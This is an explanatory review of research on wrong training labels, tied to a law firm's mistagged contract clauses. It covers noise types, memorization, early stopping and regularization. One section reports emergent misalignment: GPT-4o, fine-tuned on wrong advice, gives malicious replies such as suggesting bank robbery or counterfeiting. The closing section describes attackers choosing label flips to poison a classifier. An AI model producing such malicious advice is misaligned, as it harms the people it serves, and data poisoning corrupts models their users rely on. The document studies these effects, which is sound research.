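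Llama-2's scores rise and fall as the share of wrong labels grows. On the reviews it scored higher with 30% wrong labels than with none, and on the questions it dropped to 52.2 at 30% and recovered to 73.9 at 40%. Li and Sen repeated one condition, the reviews at 40%, with three more seeds and got accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Identical data and settings produced anything from no damage to complete failure, so one run at this flip rate is a poor predictor of another. The researchers attribute the spread to noise close to a critical level, where the order of the examples can decide whether training succeeds. They did not repeat the odd result on the questions, which could have the same cause.

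A score of 27.2% is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Llama-2 answers in text, and before fine-tuning its replies matched the expected label only 1% of the time, also far below chance. In the failed run, the model may have lost the ability to answer in the expected format as well as the ability to judge reviews.

GPT-2's accuracy of 75.5% comes from flipping labels on examples that the researchers selected for their influence on the model. When they flipped labels at random, accuracy was 82.3%, so nearly half of the loss came from the selection. Accidental errors at the same rate would probably do less harm than the table shows.

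Misspelled inputs had almost no effect by comparison. With typing errors in 40% of the training reviews, each model's accuracy on the reviews fell by less than half a point. On a third task, translation from English into French, the researchers replaced the reference translations with unrelated sentences, and the two larger models lost at most 2.4 points on a scale of 100. Unrelated sentences pull the model in many different directions, so their effects may partly cancel. But the wrong answers in the question task were also unrelated, and they lowered the same two models' scores much more.

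### Symmetric noise and pair noise on one task

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the two patterns of noise on a task that resembles the law firm's. Their model, Laya, is an encoder that reads a message and a question, such as which department should deal with the message, and gives a probability for each available option. They fine-tuned it for four epochs on 2,818 messages and tested it on 1,065 others.

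For pair noise, which they call "confusable-pair" noise, they gave each option one fixed partner, the wrong option that received the highest probability from models trained on clean labels. A mislabelled login question, for example, was always labelled as a password question. They also trained a logistic regression, which takes less compute, on the same labels, using the words and letter sequences in each message.

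| Noise | Points lost by the encoder | Points lost by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 10% | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Symmetric, 20% | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Symmetric, 40% | 8.7 | 19.5 |
| Pair, 20% | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| Pair, 40% | not run | 35.1 |

With clean labels, the encoder scored 86.9% and the logistic regression 85.9%. Pair noise at 20% lowered the encoder's accuracy more than twice as much as symmetric noise at the same rate, and nearly as much as symmetric noise at 40%. For logistic regression, the difference between the two noise types was smaller at 20% but large at 40%, where pair noise reduced accuracy to about half.

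Each encoder result with noisy labels comes from a single run. The loss of 0.2 points at 10% noise has a 95% interval from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4, so a true loss of a point or more remains possible. The other losses are too large for the choice of test messages to explain. Four clean runs with different seeds differed by only 0.1 points, but Khan and Misri warn that seeds may matter more under noise, and the Llama-2 results support that warning.

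The researchers used the test messages to choose the partners, which may have made pair noise more harmful to performance on those same messages. The gap between 3.4 and 7.4 points is therefore, if anything, too wide. Pair noise also differs from symmetric noise in two ways, because it concentrates the wrong labels on one option and that option resembles the right one. The researchers did not include a run with fixed but randomly chosen partners, which would have separated the two effects.

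Rolnick and colleagues tested unevenly distributed label noise on MNIST. They used 20 noisy labels for each correct one and skewed the noise towards digits the network often confused with the right digit, digits it seldom confused with it, or randomly chosen digits. Accuracy stayed near its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. Skewing the noise towards random digits did slightly more harm than skewing it towards confusable ones.

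The two experiments seem to disagree, because pair noise did extra damage in the encoder study even though the right label still led by about 60 points. A likely reason is that pair noise mainly affects ambiguous examples. Few digits are ambiguous, but a message about a login can easily also concern a password. Training-set size may matter too, because 2,818 messages leave only about 80 for each option.

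Ambiguous clauses are common in contracts, so the encoder study is probably the better guide for the firm. But its figures do not apply directly to indemnity clauses tagged as assignments, because the experiment switched about a fifth of every option's labels to a paired option, while a faulty import script would affect only indemnities. If indemnities make up 5% of the archive, mislabelling 20% of them changes 1% of all labels, and a 7-point fall in indemnity recall would be too small to distinguish from sampling error in overall accuracy on a 1,065-item test.

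A rare class could lose more than that. When Khan and Misri halved the training set, the drop caused by 20% symmetric noise grew from 3.4 to 5.6 points. However, "assignment" may not be the type a sound model most readily confuses with indemnity. A script pairs types by accident, whereas annotators tend to mix up types that look alike.

There is some evidence that automatic annotators, at least, tend to mistake a label for its confusable partner. A language model had written and labelled all the messages in the study, and the researchers had a model from another family relabel the test set. The two disagreed on 3.5% of the items. In 33 cases they chose different named options, and in 16 of those the second model picked the confusable partner, compared with about nine expected from random wrong choices. By interpolation, a 3.5% error rate would lower the encoder's score by 0.1 points if the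 errors were symmetric and by 1.3 points if they followed the confusable pairs.

Theory predicts that a model trained on noisy labels becomes less confident before it becomes less accurate. In the encoder study, the average confidence of the encoder trained on clean labels was 6.6 points above its accuracy, but with 40% symmetric noise it was 24.3 points below. Part of this change may come from the trainer, which adjusts the probabilities using a slice of the same mislabelled data.

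The formulas also predict how many clean examples would give the same accuracy as a noisy set. With 20% symmetric noise, all 2,818 messages gave the accuracy that about 1,100 clean ones would have given, or 39% as many. The formulas predict 36% for questions with two options and 61% for questions with twelve, and the task included both. With pair noise, the figure was only 16%, or about 455 clean messages. The researchers consider these conversions reliable only to an order of magnitude.

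### Errors from an automatic annotator

In all these experiments the researchers invented the errors, but *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) studied real errors made by large language models. These models labelled training texts by finding names and stating their type, such as person or organisation. Smaller models then learned from the labelled texts, and the researchers scored everything against labels they trusted.

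| Dataset | F1 after training on clean labels | F1 of the annotating model | F1 after training on its labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| BC5CDR | 85.4 | 74.2 | 71.2 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 73.4 | 70.3 |

Under symmetric noise, a model can become far more accurate than its labels. Here the smaller models ended within about 3 points of their annotator, usually below it, probably because a language model's mistakes follow patterns that the smaller model can learn, such as repeatedly missing the same kinds of name. Experiments with random flips may therefore underestimate the harm from a systematic annotator at the same error rate. If a firm uses a language model to tag its clauses, further training is unlikely to remove that model's recurring errors.

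### Chat models fine-tuned on wrong answers

When developers fine-tune a chat model, each training example pairs a user's request with a reply, which serves as the label. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 such examples about code, finance, health or law. They varied the share of incorrect replies from 10% to 90%. They tested obvious and subtle errors in separate runs, except in code, where they tested only obvious ones. Another language model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 new questions in each field.

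The grades for legal questions after training on obviously wrong replies were as follows:

| Wrong replies in training | Excellent | Good | Acceptable | Poor | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 78 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 86 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 89 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 6 | 76 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 75% | 5 | 51 | 3 | 4 | 37 |
| 90% | 0 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 87 |

The paper's conclusion describes a dramatic drop in performance and safety when just 10% of the data is incorrect, but its results section calls the effects of 10% to 25% incorrect data "insignificant". The table's figures for dangerous answers are consistent with the results section. With 10% incorrect data, the model gave no poor or dangerous legal answers, and 3% of its code answers were poor or dangerous, compared with 4% for the untuned model.

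The wrong replies may not have caused the drop in the share of excellent answers from 78 to 9. That share hardly changed as wrong replies rose from 10% to 75% of the training set, though more errors should have lowered it further if they were the cause. Fine-tuning itself may have taught the model to give plainer answers, in the style of the training replies. A model fine-tuned only on correct replies would show whether fine-tuning alone caused the drop, but Ouyang and colleagues used the untuned model as their 100% correct case.

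The share of legal answers that were poor or dangerous rose from 8% when half the training replies were wrong to 41% when three quarters were wrong and 90% when nine tenths were. Subtle errors did less harm at three quarters, where 10% of legal answers were poor or dangerous, but almost as much at nine tenths.

### Wrong answers in one field and bad behaviour in others

A classifier trained on wrong clause types can make mistakes only about clause types, but a chat model's behaviour can also change on subjects that were not in the training data. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o gave malicious replies to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on code with deliberate security holes, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

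Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on 6,000 incorrect replies in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. They then asked each model 44 general questions and counted the replies that showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on incorrect replies produced a misaligned model in every field, while training on correct replies did not. When a user needed cash quickly, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting money.

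The team also mixed correct and incorrect replies while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect replies for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% for insecure code. Ouyang and colleagues found a higher threshold on similar questions. Their models trained on legal data gave no malicious replies at 50% incorrect data, 2% or fewer at 75%, and 30% to 47% at 90%. Their models trained on code gave no malicious replies at any ratio.

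The model's internal activity changed at a lower share of incorrect training replies than it took to produce bad answers. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate recurring patterns. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", is active when morally dubious characters speak in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training replies were incorrect, although the model still scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions.

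The researchers suggest that the model already contains such characters from its earlier training on text. Making one of them more active is an easy way to fit wrong replies about cars, but it also affects the model's replies about banks. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) fits this account. It reports that the bad behaviour is broad but uneven across questions, and that activity inside the model before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

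The effect depends on what accompanies the wrong replies. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its replies to the general questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the same data, about 295 examples, produced a slightly higher rate, while training on 1% had a small effect. They repeated each condition with twelve combinations of seeds and data order, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

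That 5% is a share of the bad advice, used without any good advice, so it differs from a mixture in which 5% of the replies are wrong. In the OpenAI experiments, such a mixture, with 300 wrong replies and 5,700 correct ones, produced no measurable misalignment. The models, fields and graders differed, but the comparison suggests that correct examples limit the effect. This agrees with the finding on MNIST that the number of correct labels matters more than the number of wrong ones.

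The wrong replies also differed in how much they contributed to misalignment. Paulo and colleagues estimated the contribution of each piece of advice and retrained the model on selections of the data. One selection of 5% gave a misalignment rate of up to 60% and another gave only 20%, a difference that a single flip rate or mixing ratio doesn't show.

### Why these thresholds look lower than the classifiers'

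Different starting points explain much of why a convolutional network that reaches 91% accuracy with 89% of its labels wrong seems far sturdier than a chat model that changes at 25%, or at 5% when measured by its internal activity. GPT-4o answered all 100 legal questions well before fine-tuning, so further training could easily lower its score but hardly raise it. The classifiers still had much to learn. Laya, for example, scored 69.4% on its messages before fine-tuning and 78.1% after training with 40% symmetric noise. That is a gain of 8.7 points over the untuned model, the baseline Ouyang and colleagues used for GPT-4o. Khan and Misri report a loss of 8.7 points because they compare the run with a model trained on clean labels.

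The studies also measure different things. Accuracy is an average over all examples, and variation between runs easily hides a one-point loss. An ordinary chat model almost never gives malicious replies, so a rise from zero to 1% stands out. The 5% figure measures activity inside the model, not behaviour.

The chat model's threshold is not especially low on a measure closer to accuracy. Its legal answers stayed mostly sound with up to 50% obviously wrong replies in the training data and deteriorated quickly above that. Theory predicts roughly this threshold for pair noise, but a far higher one for random labels spread over ten digits. Wrong advice may behave more like pair noise because the alternative to a good answer is always the same general habit of giving bad ones.

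If the law firm used a chat model to tag its clauses, the wrong tags would be wrong replies in this sense. None of these experiments trained a chat model on mislabelled clause types, so it is unknown whether such tags would affect its behaviour elsewhere. The replies in Wang and colleagues' experiments were full sentences of bad advice or faulty explanation, which reveal far more about a character than the single word "assignment". But training on wrong mathematics answers also produced misaligned models, so the errors do not have to be dangerous advice.

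## What happens from one epoch to the next

The damage from wrong labels depends on how long training runs as well as on the flip rate. In one study of handwritten digits, a network trained with 20% of its labels wrong lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy when training stopped after six epochs, and 13 points when it continued for 200. Training usually fits patterns shared by many examples before it fits individual labels, and randomly placed wrong labels do most of their harm in this later phase.

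### How the pulls of correct and wrong labels balance

The two phases follow from the gradient. For a network that learns by cross-entropy, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, write it as

∇L = (1/n) · Σ ∇N(x) · (p − ỹ)

Here n is the number of examples and p lists the model's probabilities for example x. The given label ỹ is a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. The factor ∇N(x) describes how each weight affects the raw scores for x. The label appears only in the difference p − ỹ.

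Suppose the firm has 1,000 indemnity clauses with almost the same wording, and 100 of them are wrongly tagged "assignment". Early in training the model cannot distinguish these clauses, so it gives each the same probability p of being an indemnity. Each correctly tagged clause pulls the indemnity score up by 1 − p, and each mistagged clause pulls it down by p.

At p = 0.5, the upward pull is 900 × 0.5 = 450 and the downward pull is 100 × 0.5 = 50, so the correct labels pull nine times as hard. At p = 0.8, the pulls are 180 and 80. At p = 0.9, they balance, because 900 × 0.1 and 100 × 0.9 both equal 90.

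At that point the model classifies all 1,000 clauses correctly, including the 100 with wrong tags. The average loss is about 0.325, the lowest possible with a single shared probability. To reduce it further, the model has to give different clauses different probabilities, and the clauses now differ only in details such as a date, a party's name or a typing error. Each mistagged clause now pulls with a force of 0.9 and each correctly tagged one with only 0.1. If a detail occurs in a single mistagged clause, the other 999 clauses don't affect its weight, so training can use it to fit the wrong tag, which is called memorization.

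Liu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can go through the same two phases. In their model, each of two classes forms a cloud of points with many features, and some of the labels are replaced at random. At first the gradient points roughly in the average direction of the examples, which is close to the right one because most labels are correct. As the classifier improves, p − ỹ shrinks for the correctly labelled points and grows for the mislabelled ones. The gradient then turns towards directions unrelated to the true class, and with enough features there are enough of these to fit every wrong label. The proof requires nearly as many features as examples, so it does not apply to every linear model, but it shows that memorization does not require a deep network.

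### What counts as memorization

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit randomly assigned labels, so a perfect score on the training set doesn't prove that a network has learned anything general. Arpit and colleagues found in the same year that networks learn real patterns before they memorize noise. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (Sharon and Dar, 2024) describes both results and adds that Arpit's team saw real examples range from easy to hard even without added noise, whereas in pure noise all examples are about equally hard. Liu and colleagues' analysis of the gradient followed in 2020. In a related result from the same year, cited in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Li and colleagues found that a large network's weights must move far from their starting values to fit noisy labels,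 and stopping training early limits how far they can move.

The word "memorization" has several meanings in this literature, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, complain that many papers use it for any fitting of the training data. The strictest definition they give comes from Feldman, who compares models trained with and without the example in question:

memorization of (x, ỹ) = Pr[model trained with it answers ỹ] − Pr[model trained without it answers ỹ]

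Suppose an indemnity clause is mistagged as "assignment", and 95% of models trained with it give that label, compared with 2% of models trained without it. Its score is the difference, 0.93, so the models learned the label from that one example. Models label a typical, correctly tagged clause correctly whether or not they trained on it, so its score is about zero.

Measuring this for every example would require retraining the model many times. Most experiments instead use the memorized fraction, which is the share of mislabelled training examples for which the model's answer matches the wrong label. It takes only one training run, but it cannot distinguish wrong labels that the model has memorized from those it would have predicted anyway.

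### Measurements on handwritten digits

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) followed the memorized fraction through 200 epochs on MNIST. Their network has two hidden layers of 512 units each and about 670,000 weights. They put random wrong labels on a fixed share of the 60,000 training images and ran each condition with ten seeds. The table gives the averages.

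| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of the best | Epoch when memorized fraction passed 10% | Passed 50% | Passed 90% | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 109 | – | – | – | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11 | 18 | 44 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12 | 20 | 45 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 12 | 21 | 50 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10 | 23 | 72 | 20.0% |

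At epoch 5, with 20% of the labels wrong, the network gave the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled training images. With 80% wrong, it still gave the true digit for 83%. The memorized fraction at that epoch was 3% or less at every rate of mislabelling. It then rose past one half at around epoch 20 and ended between 96% and 98%.

The flip rate had little effect on when memorization began, but a large effect on how much it reduced test accuracy. Accuracy fell by 12 points from its peak with 20% of labels wrong and by 31 points with 40% wrong. Final accuracy was close to or slightly above the share of correct labels in the training set, which is roughly the score of a program that finds the most similar training image and copies its label, right or wrong.

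When Baygorrea and Gomes made every label wrong, test accuracy ended at 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. An image of a 3 could have any label except 3, so the network learned to avoid the correct digit. Theory predicts this reversal for ten classes when more than 90% of the labels are wrong. Labels drawn at random from all ten digits, which are right one time in ten, gave the expected 10% accuracy.

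Other training settings changed the outcome very little. Averaged over the four flip rates, the final network was 40 points worse than the best one. Using a different training algorithm, shrinking the step size over time, or mildly penalizing large weights gave a gap of between 38 and 40 points. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap was 36 points.

All these runs used one small network, simple images and synthetic errors whose probability did not depend on the image. Baygorrea and Gomes say the results still need to be tested on convolutional networks, larger datasets and real mistakes. The epoch numbers in particular do not carry over, because the number of weight updates in an epoch depends on the size of the dataset. With 60,000 images in batches of 256, one epoch makes 235 updates, while a firm with 6,000 clauses and the same batch size would make 24.

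### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping means ending training, or going back to a saved version of the model, before the model has memorized many wrong labels. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, define the ideal stopping point as the best compromise between two measures, which is where their curves cross. The first is the share of correctly labelled examples that the model has fitted, which rises during training. The second is the share of fitted examples that are correctly labelled, which falls once memorization begins.

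Finding that crossing requires the true labels, so Song and colleagues test two substitutes. If a small set of clean validation examples is available, training stops where the error on them is lowest. If the flip rate is known, training stops when the error on the noisy training labels has fallen to that rate, because a model that had fitted every correct label and no wrong one would have exactly that error. The digit experiment came close to this at epoch 5, when the training error was 21% with 20% of labels wrong and 41% with 40% wrong. But training never separates correct labels from wrong ones perfectly, and stopping by the validation error worked better in Song and colleagues' tests.

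A firm may have neither clean examples nor a known flip rate. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner, 2024) argues that held-out examples with the same noise as the training set are often enough to decide when to stop training. Under symmetric noise, this follows from the identity used to rank rules by their disagreement with noisy labels. The models at epoch 5 and epoch 50 are two such rules, and the more accurate one scores higher on the noisy held-out examples on average.

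*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) presents Label Wave, a method for deciding when to stop training without held-out data. It counts the training examples whose predicted class changes from one check to the next. The count falls as the model learns the general pattern and rises again when the model starts to fit individual wrong labels, so Label Wave stops training at the first minimum.

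Baygorrea and Gomes compared several stopping rules on the digits. For each rule, they reported how many points of test accuracy were lost compared with stopping at the best epoch.

| Stopping rule | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train for all 200 epochs | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Best score on 1,000 held-out images with noisy labels | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
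| Label Wave, with the least smoothing | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Stopping when the training loss levels off, a common habit, was almost as bad as never stopping, because the loss keeps falling while the network memorizes. Using a noisy validation set to decide when to stop worked well, but the set has to be larger at high flip rates. With 80% of labels wrong, a 9-point difference in true accuracy shrinks to 1 point when measured on noisy labels. At that rate, this method lost 3.8 points of accuracy with 500 validation images and 0.8 with 5,000. Label Wave also depended on its settings at that rate, and lost 5.6 points with the heaviest smoothing the researchers tried.

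For the firm, a noisy validation set has two weaknesses that the digit experiment could not show. Indemnities are so rare that they barely affect overall accuracy, so macro F1 or indemnity recall would be a better guide to when to stop training. And if the import script has mistagged most indemnities as assignments, a model that calls them all assignments will score higher on the noisy labels than one that classifies them correctly.

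Early stopping can also make a model worse on rare cases. Wei and colleagues report evidence that memorizing rare, unusual examples improves predictions on similar ones. If an indemnity clause has drafting found nowhere else in the archive, the model can fit its label only by memorizing it, even if the label is correct. Stopping before memorization therefore keeps the model from learning some of the wrong labels and some of the rare correct ones.

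### Cancelling the pull of wrong labels

Early-learning regularization, the method that Liu and colleagues built on their analysis, lets training continue but adds a term to the loss that opposes memorization:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/n) · Σ ln(1 − p·t)

For each example, t is a running average of the model's earlier predicted probabilities. The product p·t is large when the current prediction p agrees with that average, so the extra term lowers the loss when predictions stay close to those from the early phase. The number λ sets the strength of the term.

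If an indemnity clause is mistagged as assignment, and both the current prediction and the running average are 0.9 indemnity and 0.1 assignment, cross-entropy alone pulls the indemnity score down by 0.9. The extra term pulls it up by 0.4λ, so at λ = 2.25 the two cancel and the wrong tag has no effect. For a correctly tagged clause with the same prediction and average, the extra term increases the upward pull from 0.1 to 1.0. The method therefore strengthens correct labels at the stage when their influence would normally fade, and it needs no information about which labels are correct.

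Liu and colleagues tested it on image collections, with the following results.

| Data | Accuracy with cross-entropy | Accuracy with early-learning regularization |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric noise, 40% | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric noise, 80% | 53.8% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric noise, 40% | 80.1% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric noise, 40% | 42.7% | 73.3% |
| Clothing1M, real errors, about 38.5% | 69.1% | 72.9% |

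In the symmetric rows, a replacement label can match the true one by chance, so a nominal 40% leaves 36% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong. Clothing1M holds a million pictures from shopping websites, with labels derived from the surrounding text. Its gain of 4 points is much smaller than the others, although its error rate is similar. A more elaborate version, with two networks and blended training images, reached 74.8%. The datasets differ in other ways too, but one would expect a smaller gain if the early predictions already contain some of the real labelling errors, because the extra term then preserves those errors as well.

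### Pretrained language models

Fine-tuning a language model usually takes only a few epochs and often ends before memorization starts. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (Tänzer, Ruder and Rei, 2021) describes three phases in fine-tuning the language model BERT to find names in news text, with up to half of the training labels shuffled. Validation performance rises quickly, reaches a plateau for several epochs, then falls as the model memorizes the wrong labels. BERT learned almost no new examples in the third and fourth epochs. On the plateau, 30% label noise lowered the validation score by only 0.9%.

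A plateau makes the exact stopping point less important, and Tänzer and colleagues suggest that training for a fixed number of epochs can be enough. The plateau got shorter as they added noise. It did not appear in a BERT model with random starting weights or in an image network pretrained on other pictures, so it seems to depend on what BERT learned from text during pretraining. Two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, went through the same phases.

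The same property makes rare classes harder to learn. When the researchers removed most of the sentences containing one type of name, BERT needed about 25 examples of that type before it predicted it at all, and about 100 before its score levelled off. On a collection of biomedical texts, the minimum was nearly 50. A clause type with 20 correct examples could therefore be missing from the firm's results even if every label in the archive were right. Mistagging can also push a type that is just above the minimum below it, for example if a script mistags 10 of its 30 examples.

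Fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of added weights may reduce memorization, but they do not do so reliably. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues that found such methods more robust than full fine-tuning at flip rates of 20% to 60%. In the paper's own experiments, however, the researchers used such a method on Qwen2 and trained all the weights of GPT-2, and Qwen2 lost far more accuracy on the mislabelled reviews. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

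Tests with shuffled labels may also overstate how well BERT withstands label noise. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports a finding by Zhu and colleagues (2022) that the model withstands synthetic noise but gets substantially worse under realistic, instance-dependent noise. *NoiseBench* (2024) compared simulated errors with real ones from crowd workers, automatic rules and language models, again in texts with labelled names. Models began to reproduce the real errors immediately and the simulated ones only after a delay.

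### Wrong labels that training fits early

Real errors can follow a pattern, which the model can learn without memorizing each error. In the example of 1,000 clauses, suppose that 100 clauses contain the phrase "successors and assigns" and that 60 of the 100 wrong tags are on those clauses. When the model gives every clause a probability of 0.9 for its correct tag, the 60 mistagged clauses pull the phrase's weight towards "assignment" with a force of 60 × 0.9 = 54, and the 40 correctly tagged ones pull it back with 40 × 0.1 = 4. The net pull is 50, compared with 0.9 for a detail that occurs in only one mistagged clause. If the wrong tags were random, about 10 of the 100 clauses with the phrase would be mistagged, and the two pulls would cancel at 9 each.

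So the model learns the phrase long before it memorizes any single clause. For clauses that contain the phrase, the probability settles at a new value of 0.4, and the model calls all 100 of them assignments, including the 40 with correct tags. By Feldman's definition almost none of this is memorization, since removing any one of these clauses from the training set would not change the model's answer for it. Stopping training before memorization therefore does not prevent this kind of error.

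Pair noise can have a weaker form of the same effect. Song and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels wrong, and it began to fit wrong labels earlier under pair noise than under symmetric noise. Baygorrea and Gomes estimated how much of this early agreement with wrong labels was memorization. They gave 40% of the images of each digit the label of the next digit, and after one epoch the network's predictions matched 21% of the wrong labels. But the network also predicted the next digit for about 19% of all images in each class, mislabelled or not, so almost all the agreement came from a general tendency to predict the next digit. After correcting for this tendency, they dated the start of memorization to about epoch 7 instead of epoch 2. When 20% of labels were flipped, the early agreement was only 1%.

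Early stopping can still help under pair noise. In the digit runs with 10% to 40% pair noise, models trained to the end lost 18 points on average, while those stopped using a noisy validation set of 1,000 images lost 0.7. These digits are mostly unambiguous, and most examples of each digit still had the correct label. When a clause's wording itself makes the wrong tag likely, the model is already damaged at its best epoch, and repairing it takes better labels.

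Some experiments contradict the usual order even for random errors. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks learning arithmetic fitted the wrong labels faster than the correct ones in the first epochs, and that a three-layer network trained on MNIST showed a similar order. Both experiments used full-batch training, in which each update averages the gradient over the whole training set, whereas Baygorrea and Gomes updated the weights after every 256 images. The paper attributes the result to the larger gradient from each mislabelled example. It also found a larger gap in speed at lower flip rates. This is consistent with the gradients at the point of balance, where a wrong label produces a gradient nine times as large as a correct one does if 10% of labels are wrong, but only 2.3 times as large if 30% are. Large models are rarely trained with full batches,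 so the result mainly shows that the order depends on how the training runs.

### When memorization does little harm

Benign overfitting, in which a model fits its wrong labels and still does well on new examples, is a more serious objection to early stopping. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on sums, some of which had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add and then memorized the wrong answers. By the end, they gave the answer they had been trained on for almost every training sum, right or wrong, and the correct answer for almost every new sum.

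The harm from memorizing a mislabelled example depends on whether the details used to memorize it occur again. Suppose the firm's model gives "indemnity" a probability of 0.9 on a clause mistagged "assignment". The indemnity score is then ahead by ln 9, or about 2.2, so a slightly larger negative weight on one party's name is enough to flip the answer. This changes no other prediction if that company never appears in another contract, but if it is a regular client, its correctly drafted indemnities may all be classified as "assignment". A mislabelled sum of two four-digit numbers is easy to memorize without affecting other predictions, because the exact pair will seldom come up again. Images of the same digit overlap much more, which may be why memorization did so much harm on MNIST.

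The harm may also lie mostly in the model's last layer. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* found that networks that have memorized shuffled labels can still hold information in their internal layers that helps identify the true classes. A firm that has trained a model for too long might therefore recover some accuracy by retraining only the last layer, though it would need clean labels to do so.

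### When accuracy recovers with more training

In some long runs, test error falls, rises as the model fits wrong labels, and then falls again. Nakkiran and colleagues first reported this pattern, called epoch-wise double descent, for deep networks in 2019. It suggests that a model whose test error is rising might need more training. According to *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026), earlier work found that double descent becomes more pronounced as the share of wrong labels grows. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) removed the label noise from such an experiment, and both the rise and the second descent disappeared.

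Researchers disagree about why test error can rise and then fall again during training. Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that training for longer has an effect like using a larger model. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) argues instead that different parts of a model learn at different speeds. Each part's error falls until the part begins to overfit, then rises, and the sum of two such curves can have two low points. *Two Speeds of Learning* measured a network's internal features separately from the output layer that uses them. It found that the features got worse while test accuracy was falling, and that the wrong labels dominated the updates to the output layer while accuracy recovered. Neither explanation implies that the second low point in error must be lower than the first.

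Recovery also takes a large model and long training. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels wrong recovered within 4,000 epochs only if their layers were wide enough. Sharon and Dar, who also trained for up to 4,000 epochs, say that training past a perfect fit may or may not improve a network's internal features. In one set of Baygorrea and Gomes's runs, the digit network fitted its noisy labels almost perfectly by about epoch 120, but eighty epochs later it was still 40 points below its best, on average.

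At low flip rates, however, training to the end can work better than stopping early. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) varied the width of an image network and added up to 10% random label noise, with ten seeds per setting. At 10% noise, the wide networks' test error clearly fell a second time, but the first low point was lower, so stopping early was better. With 2.5% to 5% noise, and up to 7.5% in the widest network, test error was lowest at the end of training. With no added noise, it fell throughout. A firm that expects only a few random errors should therefore save the model at several epochs, including the last, and compare the versions on held-out clauses before deciding to stop early.

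## Experiments with wrong labels chosen to do harm

Random wrong labels partly cancel out, because some push a model's decision boundary one way and some the other. An attacker can choose wrong labels that all push the boundary the same way, on the examples that move it most. In small experiments on support vector machines (SVMs), reducing the classifier to guessing took roughly 40% to 65% as many wrong labels when researchers chose which labels to flip as when they flipped them at random.

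### How one flip moves a boundary

Suppose the firm's model gives each clause a single score, the number of words typical of indemnities minus the number typical of assignments. Four indemnities score 1, 2, 3 and 10, and four assignments score −1, −2, −3 and −10. The model codes indemnity as +1 and assignment as −1, fits a straight line to these labels by least squares, and classifies a clause as an indemnity if the line is above zero at that clause's score. With correct labels, the boundary is at a score of zero and the model classifies all eight clauses correctly. The table shows the effect of mistagging one indemnity as an assignment.

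| Score of the mistagged indemnity | New boundary | Indemnities the model now misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 2.19 | 2 of 4 |
| 10 | 4.75 | 3 of 4 |

Mistagging the clause at 10 costs the model all three ordinary indemnities, yet the model still classifies the mistagged clause itself correctly.

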